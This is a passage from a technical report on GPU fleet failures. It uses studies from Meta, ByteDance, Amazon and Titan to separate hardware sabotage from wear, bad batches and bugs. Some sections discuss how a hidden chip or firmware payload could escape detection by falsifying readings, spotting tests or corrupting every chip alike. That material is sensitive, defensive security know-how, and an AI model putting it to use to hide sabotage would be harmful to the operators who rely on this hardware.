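Error codes also miss some failures. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a South Korean cluster with 504 Nvidia Blackwell B200 GPUs. Nvidia's XID error codes identified the server and the time in only 10 of the 21 failures it analysed. One GPU never reported an XID error, even though it replaced 254 memory rows with spares in about 55 days and then disappeared from the server's device list.

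Finding the cause of a failure can take much longer than noticing it. Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure*, examined 72,550 repair tickets from four years on one AI platform. Nearly half involved more than one layer of the system, such as both hardware and firmware. Tickets involving all four layers took an average of 36.5 days to resolve, compared with 5.5 days for those confined to one. It is therefore fairly ordinary for a fault to remain unexplained after a month.

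### Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs

Some of the best recent data on a very large job come from Meta. Salpekar and colleagues reported in February 2026 that a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. If each server held eight GPUs, the usual number, the job ran on about 4,000 servers and stopped about nine times a day, or once every two and a half hours. It still spent 95 to 97 per cent of its time training. Meta recorded 678 interruptions:

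| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory, stacked beside the GPU die | 155 | 22.9% |
| Devices on the server's internal PCIe connections | 122 | 18.0% |
| Timeouts in communication between GPUs | 61 | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU compute | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
| Server maintenance | 42 | 6.2% |
| Faults in the operating system's kernel | 39 | 5.8% |
| System reboots | 38 | 5.6% |
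| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% |
| Solid-state drives | 30 | 4.4% |
| Other or unknown | 20 | 2.9% |

Salpekar and colleagues attribute 78 per cent of the interruptions to hardware. The rows that clearly describe hardware add up to only about 65 per cent, so the higher figure must include some ambiguous rows, such as kernel faults or reboots. Even the clear hardware rows include some failures that were not physical, caused by the firmware bug that stopped drives from accepting new data.

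The mix of causes also changes over time. Faulty GPU compute used to be the top cause, but it fell to fourth after Meta dealt with particular faults and began removing malfunctioning GPUs more quickly. Memory then became the top cause, partly because other problems had become rarer. An operator who saw only the rising share of memory failures might wrongly conclude that memory was becoming less reliable.

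Numerical errors and silent data corruption caused 37 interruptions, all from seven servers. If these faults had struck 4,000 servers at random, nearly all of them would have hit different servers. Tracing them took several hours to several days.

Meta's rate is about one interruption a year for every ten GPUs. Roughly a third of the interruptions involved the GPU or its memory, or 55 per cent including PCIe and numerical faults. This suggests 3 to 6 failures a year per 100 GPUs, if each of these interruptions counts as a failure. The share of GPUs that fail would be lower, because one bad GPU can cause several interruptions.

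Very large jobs seem to fail more often than their size alone would predict. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop every 50 minutes. Meta's production data show a failure every 18 minutes at that scale, and Lablup cites an outside estimate of about one every 30 minutes. Meta's rate is probably higher partly because such a job spans several buildings and depends on more network equipment.

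### Other fleets

An older, much-quoted example is Meta's training run for its 2024 language model, Llama 3, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs, or nearly eight a day. The later job had twice as many GPUs but only slightly more interruptions a day.

Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, followed two Meta clusters for 11 months. The clusters, RSC-1 and RSC-2, had the same basic design and used the same A100 GPUs, yet RSC-1 failed nearly three times as often. In the table, the rates for Llama 3 and for the B200 cluster follow from the published totals, assuming eight GPUs per server:

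| Fleet | GPUs | Failures per 1,000 servers a day | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSC-1 | 16,000 A100 | 6.5 | A server or hardware fault that ended a job on more than 128 GPUs |
| RSC-2 | 8,000 A100 | 2.3 | The same |
| Llama 3 run | 16,384 H100 | 3.8 | An unexpected interruption |
| B200 cluster | 504 B200 | 4.9 | Any logged failure, including some slowdowns |
| Meta's later job | About 32,000 | 2.3 | An unexpected interruption |

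The B200 result does not show that Blackwell GPUs are less reliable than older ones, because a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 8 could easily have produced the 17 failures seen in 55 days. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) raises different concerns about Blackwell, namely unreliability in the GB200 system and downtime from its backplane, the shared wiring that connects 72 GPUs in one rack.

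Public figures for Google's TPUs are harder to compare. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) reports 99.98 per cent availability for the TPU v4, or about 105 minutes of downtime a year for each pod, a large group of linked chips. But a pod can stay available while individual chips fail, because Google can use optical switches to route work around broken parts. The figure for Delta, about 99.3 to 99.4 per cent, is the availability of single GPU servers.

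### Why the counts differ

The largest differences in failure rates probably come from different definitions of failure. Counting every error that Cui and colleagues classed as critical would give Delta's A100 servers about 156 failures per 1,000 servers a day, at least 24 times the rate of any fleet in the table. By contrast, *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month at IBM, or about 0.7 to 1.7 failures per 1,000 servers a day if the percentages refer to servers.

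Studies of memory errors can count different things, because a single fault can produce thousands of errors. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares three supercomputers with 10,693 GPUs between them, nearly all A100s. The rate of uncorrectable errors per GPU on one of them, Polaris, was 2,556 times the rate on another, Delta. If each episode of errors counts once, Polaris had 44 and Delta had 2, and Polaris's rate per hour of GPU use was about 11 times Delta's. Even that ratio is very uncertain because Delta had so few episodes.

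Differences in age make GPU generations hard to compare. Delta's H100s had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as its A100s. Cui and colleagues attribute this mainly to the H100's larger memory, 96 gigabytes instead of 40, and the difference per gigabyte was much smaller. But they observed the H100s for only 146 days, near the start of their life, and saw 24 such errors. Engineers replaced two of the 608 H100s in that time, too few for a reliable annual rate.

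The average time between uncorrectable memory errors was 88,768 hours per H100, or about ten years. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would have about 27 such errors a day. The average does not measure how long an H100 lasts.

Cooling seems to matter less than one might expect, at least among these three supercomputers. Delta had the fewest uncorrectable errors, although its GPUs averaged 36 °C and those in Perlmutter, the largest of the three, averaged 29 °C. All three use liquid cooling, so the result is weak evidence about air-cooled fleets that run much hotter.

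Workload may explain much of the gap between RSC-1 and RSC-2. RSC-1 trained large language models, while RSC-2 focused on computer vision and ran more single-GPU jobs. Engineers also swapped GPUs about three times as often on RSC-1, so differences in how failures were counted don't fully explain the gap. Kokolis and colleagues suggest that RSC-1's workload strained its GPUs more.

### How ordinary failures cluster

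Memory errors often come in bursts. On Polaris, 98 per cent of the uncorrectable errors in 259 days of records happened on one day in October 2023. Delta had about 174,000 correctable errors in just over a year, nearly two-thirds of them on a single day. Most of the affected GPUs on Delta had errors for only one to three weeks.

A few bad machines can dominate a fleet's records. In the B200 cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job. Some of those exclusions were precautions, so not all of them indicate hardware defects. On Delta, leaving out the worst GPUs for each type of error would raise the average time between errors from 67 to 190 hours per server. Repeated restarts can exaggerate the problem further. On one of Meta's research clusters, a job on 1,024 GPUs failed and restarted 35 times, displacing other jobs 548 times.

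Failures can also cluster by rack, because machines in a rack share power, cooling and network equipment. On Delta, the cabinets with the most memory errors changed from month to month. That pattern fits temporary local problems better than a permanent fault in one cabinet, although Zhu and colleagues could not identify the cause.

Temperature can produce a similar pattern. *SSH-Net* (2026) finds that GPUs at the top of each cabinet in the older Titan supercomputer were less likely to survive than those at the bottom, perhaps because of heat. But Zhu and colleagues found only weak correlations between memory errors and temperature, from 0.01 to 0.19, where 1 would be a perfect match. A group of failures in a hot rack is therefore unsurprising, but heat may not be the cause.

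Chips from one production batch may share a defect, and operators often install a whole delivery in neighbouring racks on the same day. Failures from a bad batch can then look like failures caused by a bad rack or triggered by a timer. To tell these apart, the operator needs a record of each chip's serial number, delivery and installation date that stays with the chip when it moves to another server.

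Firmware and drivers can cause larger clusters of failures because one update reaches so many machines. RSC-1's 30-day average failure rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 per 1,000 servers a day. A driver bug was the main cause of failures in late 2023. Meta then added a check for missing connections to file storage, which became a leading source of recorded failures. New checks tend to make the failure rate appear to rise because they reveal faults that were probably there before. In early summer 2024, network-link faults on a few servers temporarily raised the rate again.

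*From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) describes similar spikes in repairs to fbnic, a network card that a large data-centre operator designed for itself. A start-up problem caused the first spike. Another came as the number of cards tripled and a fault appeared in how they worked with the rack switches. Engineers resolved both within six to ten weeks, largely through firmware updates. Apart from these spikes, the card's failure rate settled at 0.2 to 0.9 per 1,000 servers a month, about the same as for cards from outside suppliers.

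### A fleet of 100,000 chips

Suppose an operator has 100,000 accelerators and 6 per cent fail each year, the upper end of the range suggested by Meta's job. It should expect 6,000 failures a year, or about 16 a day and 115 a week. At the same rate, the hypothetical fleet of 20,000 described earlier would lose about three chips a day, rather than the 20 in that example.

If the failures are independent, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how often random events happen when their average rate is constant. Its standard deviation, a measure of the usual spread, is the square root of the average. For a day this is about 4, and for a week about 11. Chance alone would produce about 94 to 136 failures in 95 per cent of weeks. The daily figures would be:

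| Failures in one day | How often chance alone would produce them |
|---|---|
| 9 to 25 | On about 96 per cent of days |
| 29 or more | About once a year |
| 35 or more | About once in 60 years |
| 40 or more | About once in 4,000 years |

An alarm that sounded whenever the daily failure count fell below 9 or rose above 25 would go off on about 13 days a year in a healthy fleet. A day with 40 failures would be strong evidence that some of them had a shared cause, but very weak evidence of sabotage, because a bad update or a cooling fault could easily produce the same number.

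A payload that killed five extra chips a day would raise average failures to about 150 a week. With a perfectly steady baseline, chance would produce a week that bad only about once in 20 years, so the operator would probably notice within a week or two. A real baseline is much less steady. If this fleet's failure rate varied as much as RSC-1's, ordinary faults could raise its monthly average from 16 failures a day to more than 100, and five extra failures a day would be very hard to detect.

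The operator can make the baseline steadier by counting a shared event once. If a power fault disables 72 GPUs in one rack, recording 72 independent failures would more than quadruple an average day's total. The operator can instead record one rack event and list the 72 affected chips separately. It also makes sense to calculate separate rates for each chip model, age group and firmware version, because a rate for the whole fleet could change simply because new chips arrived. The date of every new health check is worth noting too.

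## Finding slow chips and wrong results

A chip can slow down or miscalculate without reporting an error, and then the only evidence is its speed and its results. Operators usually look for these problems by comparing each chip with others doing the same work.

### The pace of the slowest chip

The chips in a large training job combine their results at every step, so each step takes as long as the slowest chip. If 999 chips take 10 seconds per step and one takes 10.5, the 999 wait half a second and every step takes 5 per cent longer, although the average chip has slowed by only 0.005 per cent. In a job on 10,000 accelerators at $2 per GPU-hour, one such chip would waste about $950 an hour. The loss is smaller if part of the delay overlaps with a wait that would have happened anyway.

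A straggler is a chip or server that holds up the others. In *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) examined 3,079 training jobs from early 2024 at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, each using at least 128 GPUs. They recorded how long each operation took, then simulated the same job with every operation taking its normal time. By this measure, 42.5 per cent of the jobs were at least 10 per cent slower than in the simulation, and stragglers wasted 10.4 per cent of all the GPU-hours.

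Most of the causes were unrelated to faulty chips. More often, the job's own software had divided the work unevenly, for example by giving too much to the GPUs that handled the model's last layers. Problems with a few workers (a worker is one GPU and the process that controls it) explained more than half of the slowdown in only 1.7 per cent of the straggling jobs. But those jobs took about three times as long as they should have, compared with 1.28 times for the average straggling job.

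ByteDance's health checks had probably removed many bad machines beforehand, so hardware may cause a larger share of slowdowns elsewhere. Lablup cites a study of clusters with over 10,000 GPUs in which 59 per cent of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs had a component that slowed down without failing. An operator can often tell whether a slow chip or its work is causing the delay by giving that work to another chip. If the delay moves with the work, the original chip is probably healthy.

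### Straggler detection

The operator first needs to record how long every step takes. The South Korean cluster that Lablup studied did not do this, so its engineers noticed slow servers only when one session ran at a different speed from another.

All the chips finish a step together, so the step time doesn't show which one is slow. Meta's tool measures how long each GPU spends in the operations that combine results. A slow GPU starts these operations last and hardly waits for the others, so the GPU with the shortest total is usually the one causing the delay. Salpekar and colleagues report that the tool collects these times every 5 to 20 seconds and can analyse a job on 32,000 GPUs in under 5 seconds. When they injected about 1,500 faults into smaller jobs, it identified the right server 97.8 per cent of the time. However, those faults made the jobs hang, and a slight slowdown may be harder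 to trace.

Liu, Patni and colleagues (2026), in *Guard*, describe a system that Amazon uses on thousands of GPUs. It compares each server's temperature, clock speed, power draw and network traffic with those of other servers in the same job. It flags a server only if several readings stay abnormal for some time, and the response depends on how much the job has slowed:

- If the job has not slowed, the server keeps working under closer watch.
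- If the job is about 10 per cent slower, engineers wait for the next saved copy of the model before acting.
- If the job is at least 20 per cent slower or has stalled, they restart it at once with a replacement server.

When a GPU lowers its clock speed, it also reports a throttle reason, such as heat or a power limit, which can quickly explain an ordinary slowdown. In one of Amazon's servers, a GPU at 50 °C ran at 1.93 gigahertz while another at 77 °C ran at 1.38 gigahertz. If a GPU reported throttling because of heat while its coolant and neighbours were cool, the operator would have good reason to investigate.

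Flagged servers then run a one- to two-hour benchmark that measures the sustained speed of each GPU and of the links between GPUs, and then tests servers in pairs. Liu and colleagues found that standard stress tests missed many slow servers because the tests are short and mainly check that the hardware works. Communication software can also hide a fault. When one network adapter failed, the software sent its traffic through another. Each step then took 8.7 seconds instead of 8.4, and no alarm went off.

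With the full system in place, the average step time fell from 17 seconds to 10, and the variation between runs fell from 20 per cent to 1 per cent. In a test sample, its warnings wrongly flagged 12.4 per cent of healthy servers and missed 7.8 per cent of slow ones. At those rates, in a fleet of 2,500 servers of which 25 were slow, they would flag 23 of the slow servers and about 307 healthy ones. Because most warnings would be false, the benchmark is essential for checking them.

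Amazon runs the benchmark after a warning or a repair. An operator worried about a payload should also run the benchmark on a schedule, on a few servers at a time, and compare the results with those from the day the servers arrived. This can catch a 5 per cent slowdown across every GPU, which comparing the GPUs with one another would miss. Neither comparison would catch a payload that had been slowing the chips since delivery, so the operator would have to rely on the vendor's published speeds or other customers' results.

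The tests themselves can cause slowdowns. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a diagnostic run that accidentally removed a fixed clock setting, which made the GPUs run slower until engineers traced the cause. It makes sense to record the clock and power settings before and after each test.

### Readings that could be false

Most of the readings an operator sees come from the GPU itself. Its firmware could report a normal clock speed while running more slowly, or give a false reason for throttling. Attestation would not reveal this if the vendor's official firmware contained the payload. The main readings can be checked from outside:

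| Reading | Source | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed and throttle reason | GPU firmware | Time a fixed job from another machine |
| Power draw | GPU sensors and firmware | Meter on the server's or rack's power supply |
| Temperature | GPU sensors and firmware | Temperature of the air or coolant leaving the server |
| How busy the GPU is | GPU counters | Amount of correct work finished per hour |
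| Memory errors | GPU counters | Write known data, then read it back |

Liu and colleagues found that readings can be misleading without deliberate tampering. Some servers reported normal clock speeds and seemed fully busy, but drew 10 to 15 per cent less power than average and did less work.

A server's power meter is better at detecting a slowdown across all its chips than in just one. Suppose an eight-GPU server draws 10 kilowatts, and one 700-watt GPU slows down and draws 35 watts less. The server's power falls by only 0.35 per cent, which a typical meter could easily miss. If all eight GPUs do the same, it falls by 2.8 per cent. But power doesn't measure speed directly, and a payload could waste energy to keep the total normal.

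Timing is harder to fake because a separate machine can send the GPU a job that normally takes 60 seconds and time the reply with its own clock. A 5 per cent slowdown adds 3 seconds, while the network usually adds only milliseconds. The machine should use new random numbers each time and check some of the answers, so that the GPU cannot return a stored or incomplete result. A payload might still detect the test and run at full speed, so the operator should also time real work.

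### Replaying a step and voting

Wrong results are harder to notice than slow chips. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 GPUs at ByteDance that had silently corrupted data. Their clock speeds, temperatures and memory-error counts looked the same as those of healthy GPUs. Some failed every time the team repeated the work that had exposed them, while others failed as rarely as once in 100 million attempts.

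The basic test is to run the same calculation twice and compare checksums, short numbers computed from the results. This works only if a healthy GPU gives exactly the same answer each time. It may not, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 gives 1,000 if the computer adds from left to right, but 1,010 if it adds the two fours first. Training software often changes the order to save time. ByteDance kept the order fixed throughout its training jobs, and Zheng and colleagues measured a change of less than 0.01 per cent in the time per training step.

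Zhang, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting for Hardware Diversity*, describe how Meta uses replay on its AMD MI350X GPUs:

1. The software replays a training step and compares checksums. A mismatch shows that something in the step was not repeatable, and the check separates errors on a chip from differences caused by communication.
2. All the GPUs in the affected server run the same calculation, and the software compares every pair of results.
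3. The GPU that disagrees with all its peers is the culprit.
4. The system automatically quarantines the whole server.

Comparing eight GPUs with each other gives 28 pairs. If one GPU is faulty, its seven pairs disagree and the other 21 agree. Meta runs the same check during burn-in, the period of heavy testing before a server enters service. The check caught more than twice as much silent data corruption as the vendor's field-health tool, but that ratio doesn't show how many faulty GPUs both methods missed.

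Burn-in cannot replace later checks. Only a quarter of the faults that Zheng and colleagues tracked appeared before the GPUs entered service, and 40 per cent appeared after about a year. Vendor tools' detection rates vary widely with the GPUs tested. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* reports a 70 per cent detection rate for Nvidia's diagnostic tool. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that vendor tests caught only two of eight faulty machines, but all eight had already passed strict stress tests, which would have removed machines whose faults were easier to detect.

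Lei and colleagues built a system that checks calculations during training and repeats suspicious ones when a GPU would otherwise be idle. Over 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs and slowed training by 0.86 per cent. Only three had caused a visible failure. At that rate, a fleet of 20,000 GPUs would have an incident about every four days. Repeating a calculation once can miss a fault. When the team ran a small training job 50 times on a faulty GPU, only one run went wrong.

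Google replays a training step only when its measurements look suspicious. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google replayed about 0.25 per cent of steps, and that 6 per cent of those replays revealed real hardware corruption. That is about one corrupted step in 6,700, not counting any that looked normal.

Another method is to compare the copies of the model that a large job keeps on different groups of GPUs. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes periodically hashing the weights to check that the copies are identical. This adds little overhead and has also exposed software bugs. But it mainly catches errors in one copy's weight update. An error earlier in the step can enter the average that all the copies share, so the copies will match even though they are wrong.

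### What natural corruption looks like

People often picture silent corruption as one bit flipping from 0 to 1 or back. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, found that this is the less common case on a GPU. They simulated a data-centre GPU gate by gate, reduced to two cores, and permanently fixed individual signals at 0 or 1. They ran 63 small test programs and examined about 600 million wrong values:

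| Type of wrong value | Share |
|---|---|
| Zero instead of the right answer | 50.68% |
| An ordinary but wrong number | 48.31% |
| NaN or infinity | 1.01% |

Fewer than 40 per cent of the ordinary wrong numbers differed from the right answer by a single bit, so single-bit errors made up less than a fifth of all errors. Studies of ordinary processors have reported single-bit shares of 72 to 98 per cent. The bits that set a number's rough size changed least often, which means many of the errors were small.

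Software that checks only for NaNs and infinities would therefore miss nearly all the wrong values when they first appear, although some would lead to NaNs later in training. The share of zeros may be lower in real use, because the test programs' memory initially held zeros. A calculation that never ran left a zero in the tests, but in a real job it might leave old data.

The errors also followed patterns, with wrong values often recurring at every second, fourth, eighth or sixteenth position, because a GPU sends many calculations through the same circuits. Lei and colleagues found a similar pattern on a real GPU, where errors came in groups of four at regular intervals. They traced them to one execution unit, which failed only on matrix multiplication. An operator who saves the positions of wrong values, not just checksum failures, can use those positions to find the faulty circuit.

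### When every chip makes the same mistake

Replay and voting fail if every chip makes the same error. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and in that case their system falls back on machines known to be good and on the vendor's diagnostics. This approach is reasonable for natural defects, which are rare and mostly independent, but a payload shared by every chip in a server could make all 28 pairs of chips produce the same wrong answer.

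Voting can flag the wrong chip. Suppose seven GPUs have an active payload and the eighth is a clean replacement from another batch. The clean GPU's output differs from that of all the others, so the system identifies it as faulty. An operator should therefore test a quarantined GPU against an outside reference before returning or scrapping it.

The remedy is to repeat some of the work on hardware that is unlikely to have the same payload:

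| Reference | What it could expose | What it could miss | Should results match exactly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model with older firmware | A payload in the new firmware | A payload in the silicon | Usually, with the same software |
| Same model from another batch | A change made to some batches | A payload in the shared design | Yes, with the same software |
| Another generation from the same vendor | A payload in one generation | A circuit or firmware used in both | No |
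| Another make | A payload from one vendor | A circuit block from a shared supplier | No |

Chips of different makes and generations can give different results without being faulty. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) notes that Nvidia's matrix-multiplication circuits generally follow no numerical standard. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) cites tests showing that Nvidia's V100 GPU keeps its running totals to 24 bits, the A100 to 25 and the H100 to 26. Both papers describe software that imitates these circuits bit for bit. An operator could run this software on an ordinary processor and expect its results to match the chip's exactly, though it would be slow and would cover only matrix multiplication.

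Comparing finished training runs is too crude a way to find wrong results. Meta trains tens of models on both AMD and Nvidia GPUs, and Zhang and colleagues report that the training loss differs between the two by no more than 0.3 per cent. This is good evidence against a large error on either make, but a harmful error could have a smaller effect on the loss. When Zheng and colleagues deliberately changed a tenth of the values in a training run by 1 or 10 per cent, the loss at first moved by less than 5 per cent, and the difference became harder to see as training continued.

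A better test is to give both makes of chip the same inputs for a small part of one step and compare the results directly. The operator can first repeat this many times on hardware it trusts to record how much the results normally differ, then investigate anything well outside that range. Zeros in place of large numbers would stand out immediately. Errors in only the last bits could stay hidden, but if they always pushed results in the same direction, they might show up in the average of thousands of comparisons. Rounding differences can also push results in one direction, so the operator would need to allow for them.

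An operator can also check a matrix multiplication without repeating it. If a GPU reports that A × B = C, the operator can choose a random list of numbers, r, and check that A × (B × r) equals C × r. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the check takes 300 million multiplications of individual numbers, compared with a trillion for the full calculation. Lei and colleagues run a similar check on the GPUs themselves, with r set to all ones. Running it on the server's main processor would avoid relying on the suspect chip. The check must allow for small rounding differences, and it works much better on results that the GPU has not yet shortened to 16 bits. In Lei and colleagues' tests, checking the shortened results missed errors about 10,000 times larger than the smallest ones found by checking the full results.

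An operator can look for wrong results by checking a small random sample of the work. Suppose a job uses 20,000 GPUs and a reference group repeats the work of 20 of them, chosen at random, in every step. The group would need about 20 GPUs of similar speed, which would cost about $350,000 a year at $2 per GPU-hour. If a payload corrupted the work of 1 per cent of the GPUs in each step, the first corrupted result would reach the reference group after about five steps on average. At a corruption rate of one in a million, that would take about 50,000 steps. The operator would have to copy the inputs to the reference group, and should use real training data because a test program might never trigger the payload.

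## Telling sabotage from wear, defects and accidents

An operator who suspects sabotage should first check whether failures have risen by more than chance would explain. If they have, the operator should compare them with the pattern each possible cause would produce, then test for the causes that still fit. This procedure can usually identify the kind of fault but can rarely show that somebody intended it, because a deliberate timer and a programming mistake can make chips fail in exactly the same way.

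### Checking whether the rise exceeds chance

The fleet of 100,000 accelerators described earlier expects 115 failures a week. Suppose that a hidden payload adds 10 per cent, or 11.5 failures a week. One week's count would not reveal it, because chance alone often moves the count by 11 in either direction. Over several weeks, though, the extra failures add up faster than the effect of chance. After n weeks:

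extra failures = 11.5 × n

standard deviation = √(115 × n)

The extra failures reach three standard deviations after just under eight weeks, when they number about 90. In a healthy fleet, chance would produce an excess that large in only about one in 740 eight-week periods. But an operator who checks 100 groups separately, such as each batch at each site, has about a one-in-eight chance of at least one false alarm in each period.

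A smaller rise takes much longer to stand out:

| Hidden rise in failures | Time to reach three standard deviations | Extra failures by then |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 days | 18 |
| 10% | 8 weeks | 90 |
| 5% | 7 months | 180 |
| 2% | 3.8 years | 450 |
| 1% | 15 years | 900 |

The last column is nine divided by the rise, so it doesn't depend on fleet size, but a larger fleet reaches that number sooner.

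These times assume that the operator knows the normal failure rate exactly and that it never changes. Estimating the rate from the previous year's records adds only about a week to the eight weeks. A changing rate is a much bigger problem. Chips age, new deliveries arrive, and a driver update or a new health check can change the failure count overnight. In the Meta job that Salpekar and colleagues describe, PCIe device faults were negligible in one version and the second-largest cause of interruptions in the next.

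Users also change their behaviour when hardware becomes unreliable. Wang, Oral and colleagues studied a supercomputer whose GPUs failed unusually often in 2016 in *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System*. Some users switched to smaller jobs, and others reserved one or two spare servers so that a job could restart automatically. The share of jobs that failed fell from 19 per cent in 2015 to 14 per cent in 2016, which on its own would have suggested that the machine was improving.

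If ordinary causes make the fleet's average failure rate vary by about 20 per cent from month to month, the 10 per cent rise would take a little over three years to reach three standard deviations. By then the payload would have destroyed about 1,900 accelerators, worth $57 million at the price of $30,000 each assumed earlier. If those changes lasted for many months at a time, as they often do, the rise might never stand out in the total.

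But 1,900 accelerators over three years is only about 0.6 per cent of the fleet a year. A payload that kills chips can therefore cause expensive but minor losses that look like ordinary failures, but it can't remove much of a fleet's computing power without being obvious.

### What each explanation predicts

Once the rise is clearly real, the operator can sort the failures by age, site, firmware and so on. Engineers call one shared source of many failures a common cause. The table shows what four ordinary kinds of cause would predict, alongside sabotage:

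| | Wear | Bad batch | Environment | Accidental bug | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip age | Older chips fail first | Often early, sometimes after years | Any age | Any age, unless a counter is involved | Any age, or one exact age |
| Hours of use | Failures rise with use | Some effect | Little effect | Sometimes one exact number of hours | The same as a bug, or the same as wear |
| Calendar date | Spread over many months | Spread over weeks or months | Follows a heatwave, power fault or change in the air | Often soon after an update | Possibly one day or hour |
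| Site | All sites, hotter ones first | Wherever the batch went | One site, room or rack | Every site with that version | All sites, or one chosen target |
| Batch | Little effect at equal age | Nearly all from one batch | Little effect | Little effect | One batch, one model or no pattern |
| Firmware version | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | One version or family | One version, or no effect if in silicon |
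| Workload | Heavy work speeds it up | May expose the defect | Hot, heavy work suffers most | One kind of work may trigger it | One kind of work may trigger it |
| Power cycle | Rarely helps | Rarely helps | May help once conditions improve | Often helps for a while | May help, or do nothing |

The table is more useful for identifying ordinary causes than for identifying sabotage. A payload in firmware would look like a bug, while the altered multipliers that Heidary and Joardar simulated would look like wear or a bad batch. If accelerators at several sites stopped completely on the same day, wear would be very unlikely, but a faulty update would explain the failure at least as well as an attack.

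The rows also tend to overlap, since the chips in one delivery often share their age, batch, firmware and building. An operator can reduce this overlap in advance by splitting each delivery between sites and staggering firmware updates. The date row also needs accurate clocks. Ahlgren, Andersson and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale System Monitoring Experiences and Recommendations*, warn that engineers can link unrelated events when machines' clocks drift apart.

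Automatic diagnosis is unlikely to suggest sabotage. Kulkarni and colleagues derived their fault categories from past repairs and acknowledge that the list omits anything that has never happened, such as supply-chain contamination. A repair system built this way would probably classify a payload's effects as a familiar fault. Kulkarni and colleagues also examined the pre-launch test plans for three AI platforms, in which none of the 1,076 test cases checked how the firmware behaved.

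### The Titan supercomputer

The best public example of such an investigation concerns Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs, one in each server. The GPUs worked well for more than two years, then began to fail permanently in growing numbers, roughly as they would under a planted ageing attack. The investigation found that the cause was a manufacturing fault.

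*Cray System Monitoring* (Ahlgren, Andersson and colleagues) reports that about one GPU module a day failed until July 2015. The rate reached three a day by February 2016, six by July and nearly eleven by early autumn. Each failure crashed the job that was using the GPU.

Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that uncorrectable double-bit memory errors ended 47 jobs in the first two months of 2016, compared with 58 in all of 2015. At the 2015 rate, two months would have brought nine or ten, so 47 was about 12 standard deviations too high, too many for chance to be a plausible explanation. The staff still did not see how serious the problem was until April. Healthy GPUs also have occasional double-bit errors, so the staff removed a GPU only after it had had several, and a failing one could crash several jobs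 before then.

The laboratory, Nvidia and Titan's builder, Cray, investigated many possible causes. They looked at changes in Nvidia's firmware and Cray's operating system, and at the temperature, flow, humidity and quality of the air. They checked each failed GPU's position, part number, workload, and manufacturing and delivery dates. They also asked where other modules made at the same time had gone, and whether those were failing too. In the accompanying slides, *Cray System Monitoring*, the laboratory calls its analysis of the environment and of when and where failures occurred "time-consuming and inconclusive".

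Laboratory analysis of failed parts revealed the cause. Nvidia examined one failed module and found a few tiny resistors on the circuit board with resistance far above specification. More failed modules had the same fault. Engineers cut through the resistors, looked at them under a microscope and analysed their chemistry with X-rays. They found that sulphur had reacted with silver inside the resistors to form silver sulphide, which eventually broke the electrical connection. The manufacturing process should have used sulphur-resistant parts but had not. Zimmer and colleagues date the discovery to late 2016, more than a year after the rise began, and note that the GPU chip itself was sound.

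This cause fits more than one column of the table. A manufacturing mistake made the modules vulnerable, sulphur in the air damaged them, and the damage built up with time and heat. An operator who blamed only a bad batch, the environment or wear would have been partly right.

Statisticians later used the records to work out which GPUs had failed soonest. They used survival analysis, a method from medical research that takes account of the chips still working as well as those that have failed. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 chips fail in their first year, the operator then retires 390 healthy ones, and 30 of the remaining 600 fail in their second year. Dividing 40 failures by 1,000 chips gives 4 per cent, which is too low because the retired chips were not in use for the second year. The Kaplan-Meier method instead multiplies the survival rates for each year, 0.99 × 0.95, to get a two-year survival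 rate of about 94 per cent and a failure rate of nearly 6 per cent. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) combined this with the Cox model, which estimates how much a factor such as position raises the failure rate among chips of the same age. The data and code are public, so other operators can try the same analysis.

*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) applies a more detailed model to 19,319 GPUs first installed before 2016. Of these, 3,093 failed with double-bit errors and 1,127 lost contact with their server. The lost connections peaked at about three and a half years of age. The double-bit errors had two peaks, one at around the same age, so Min and colleagues suspect two separate causes. They analysed the older GPUs separately because the newer ones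 failed differently, and mixing the two would have given a misleading curve.

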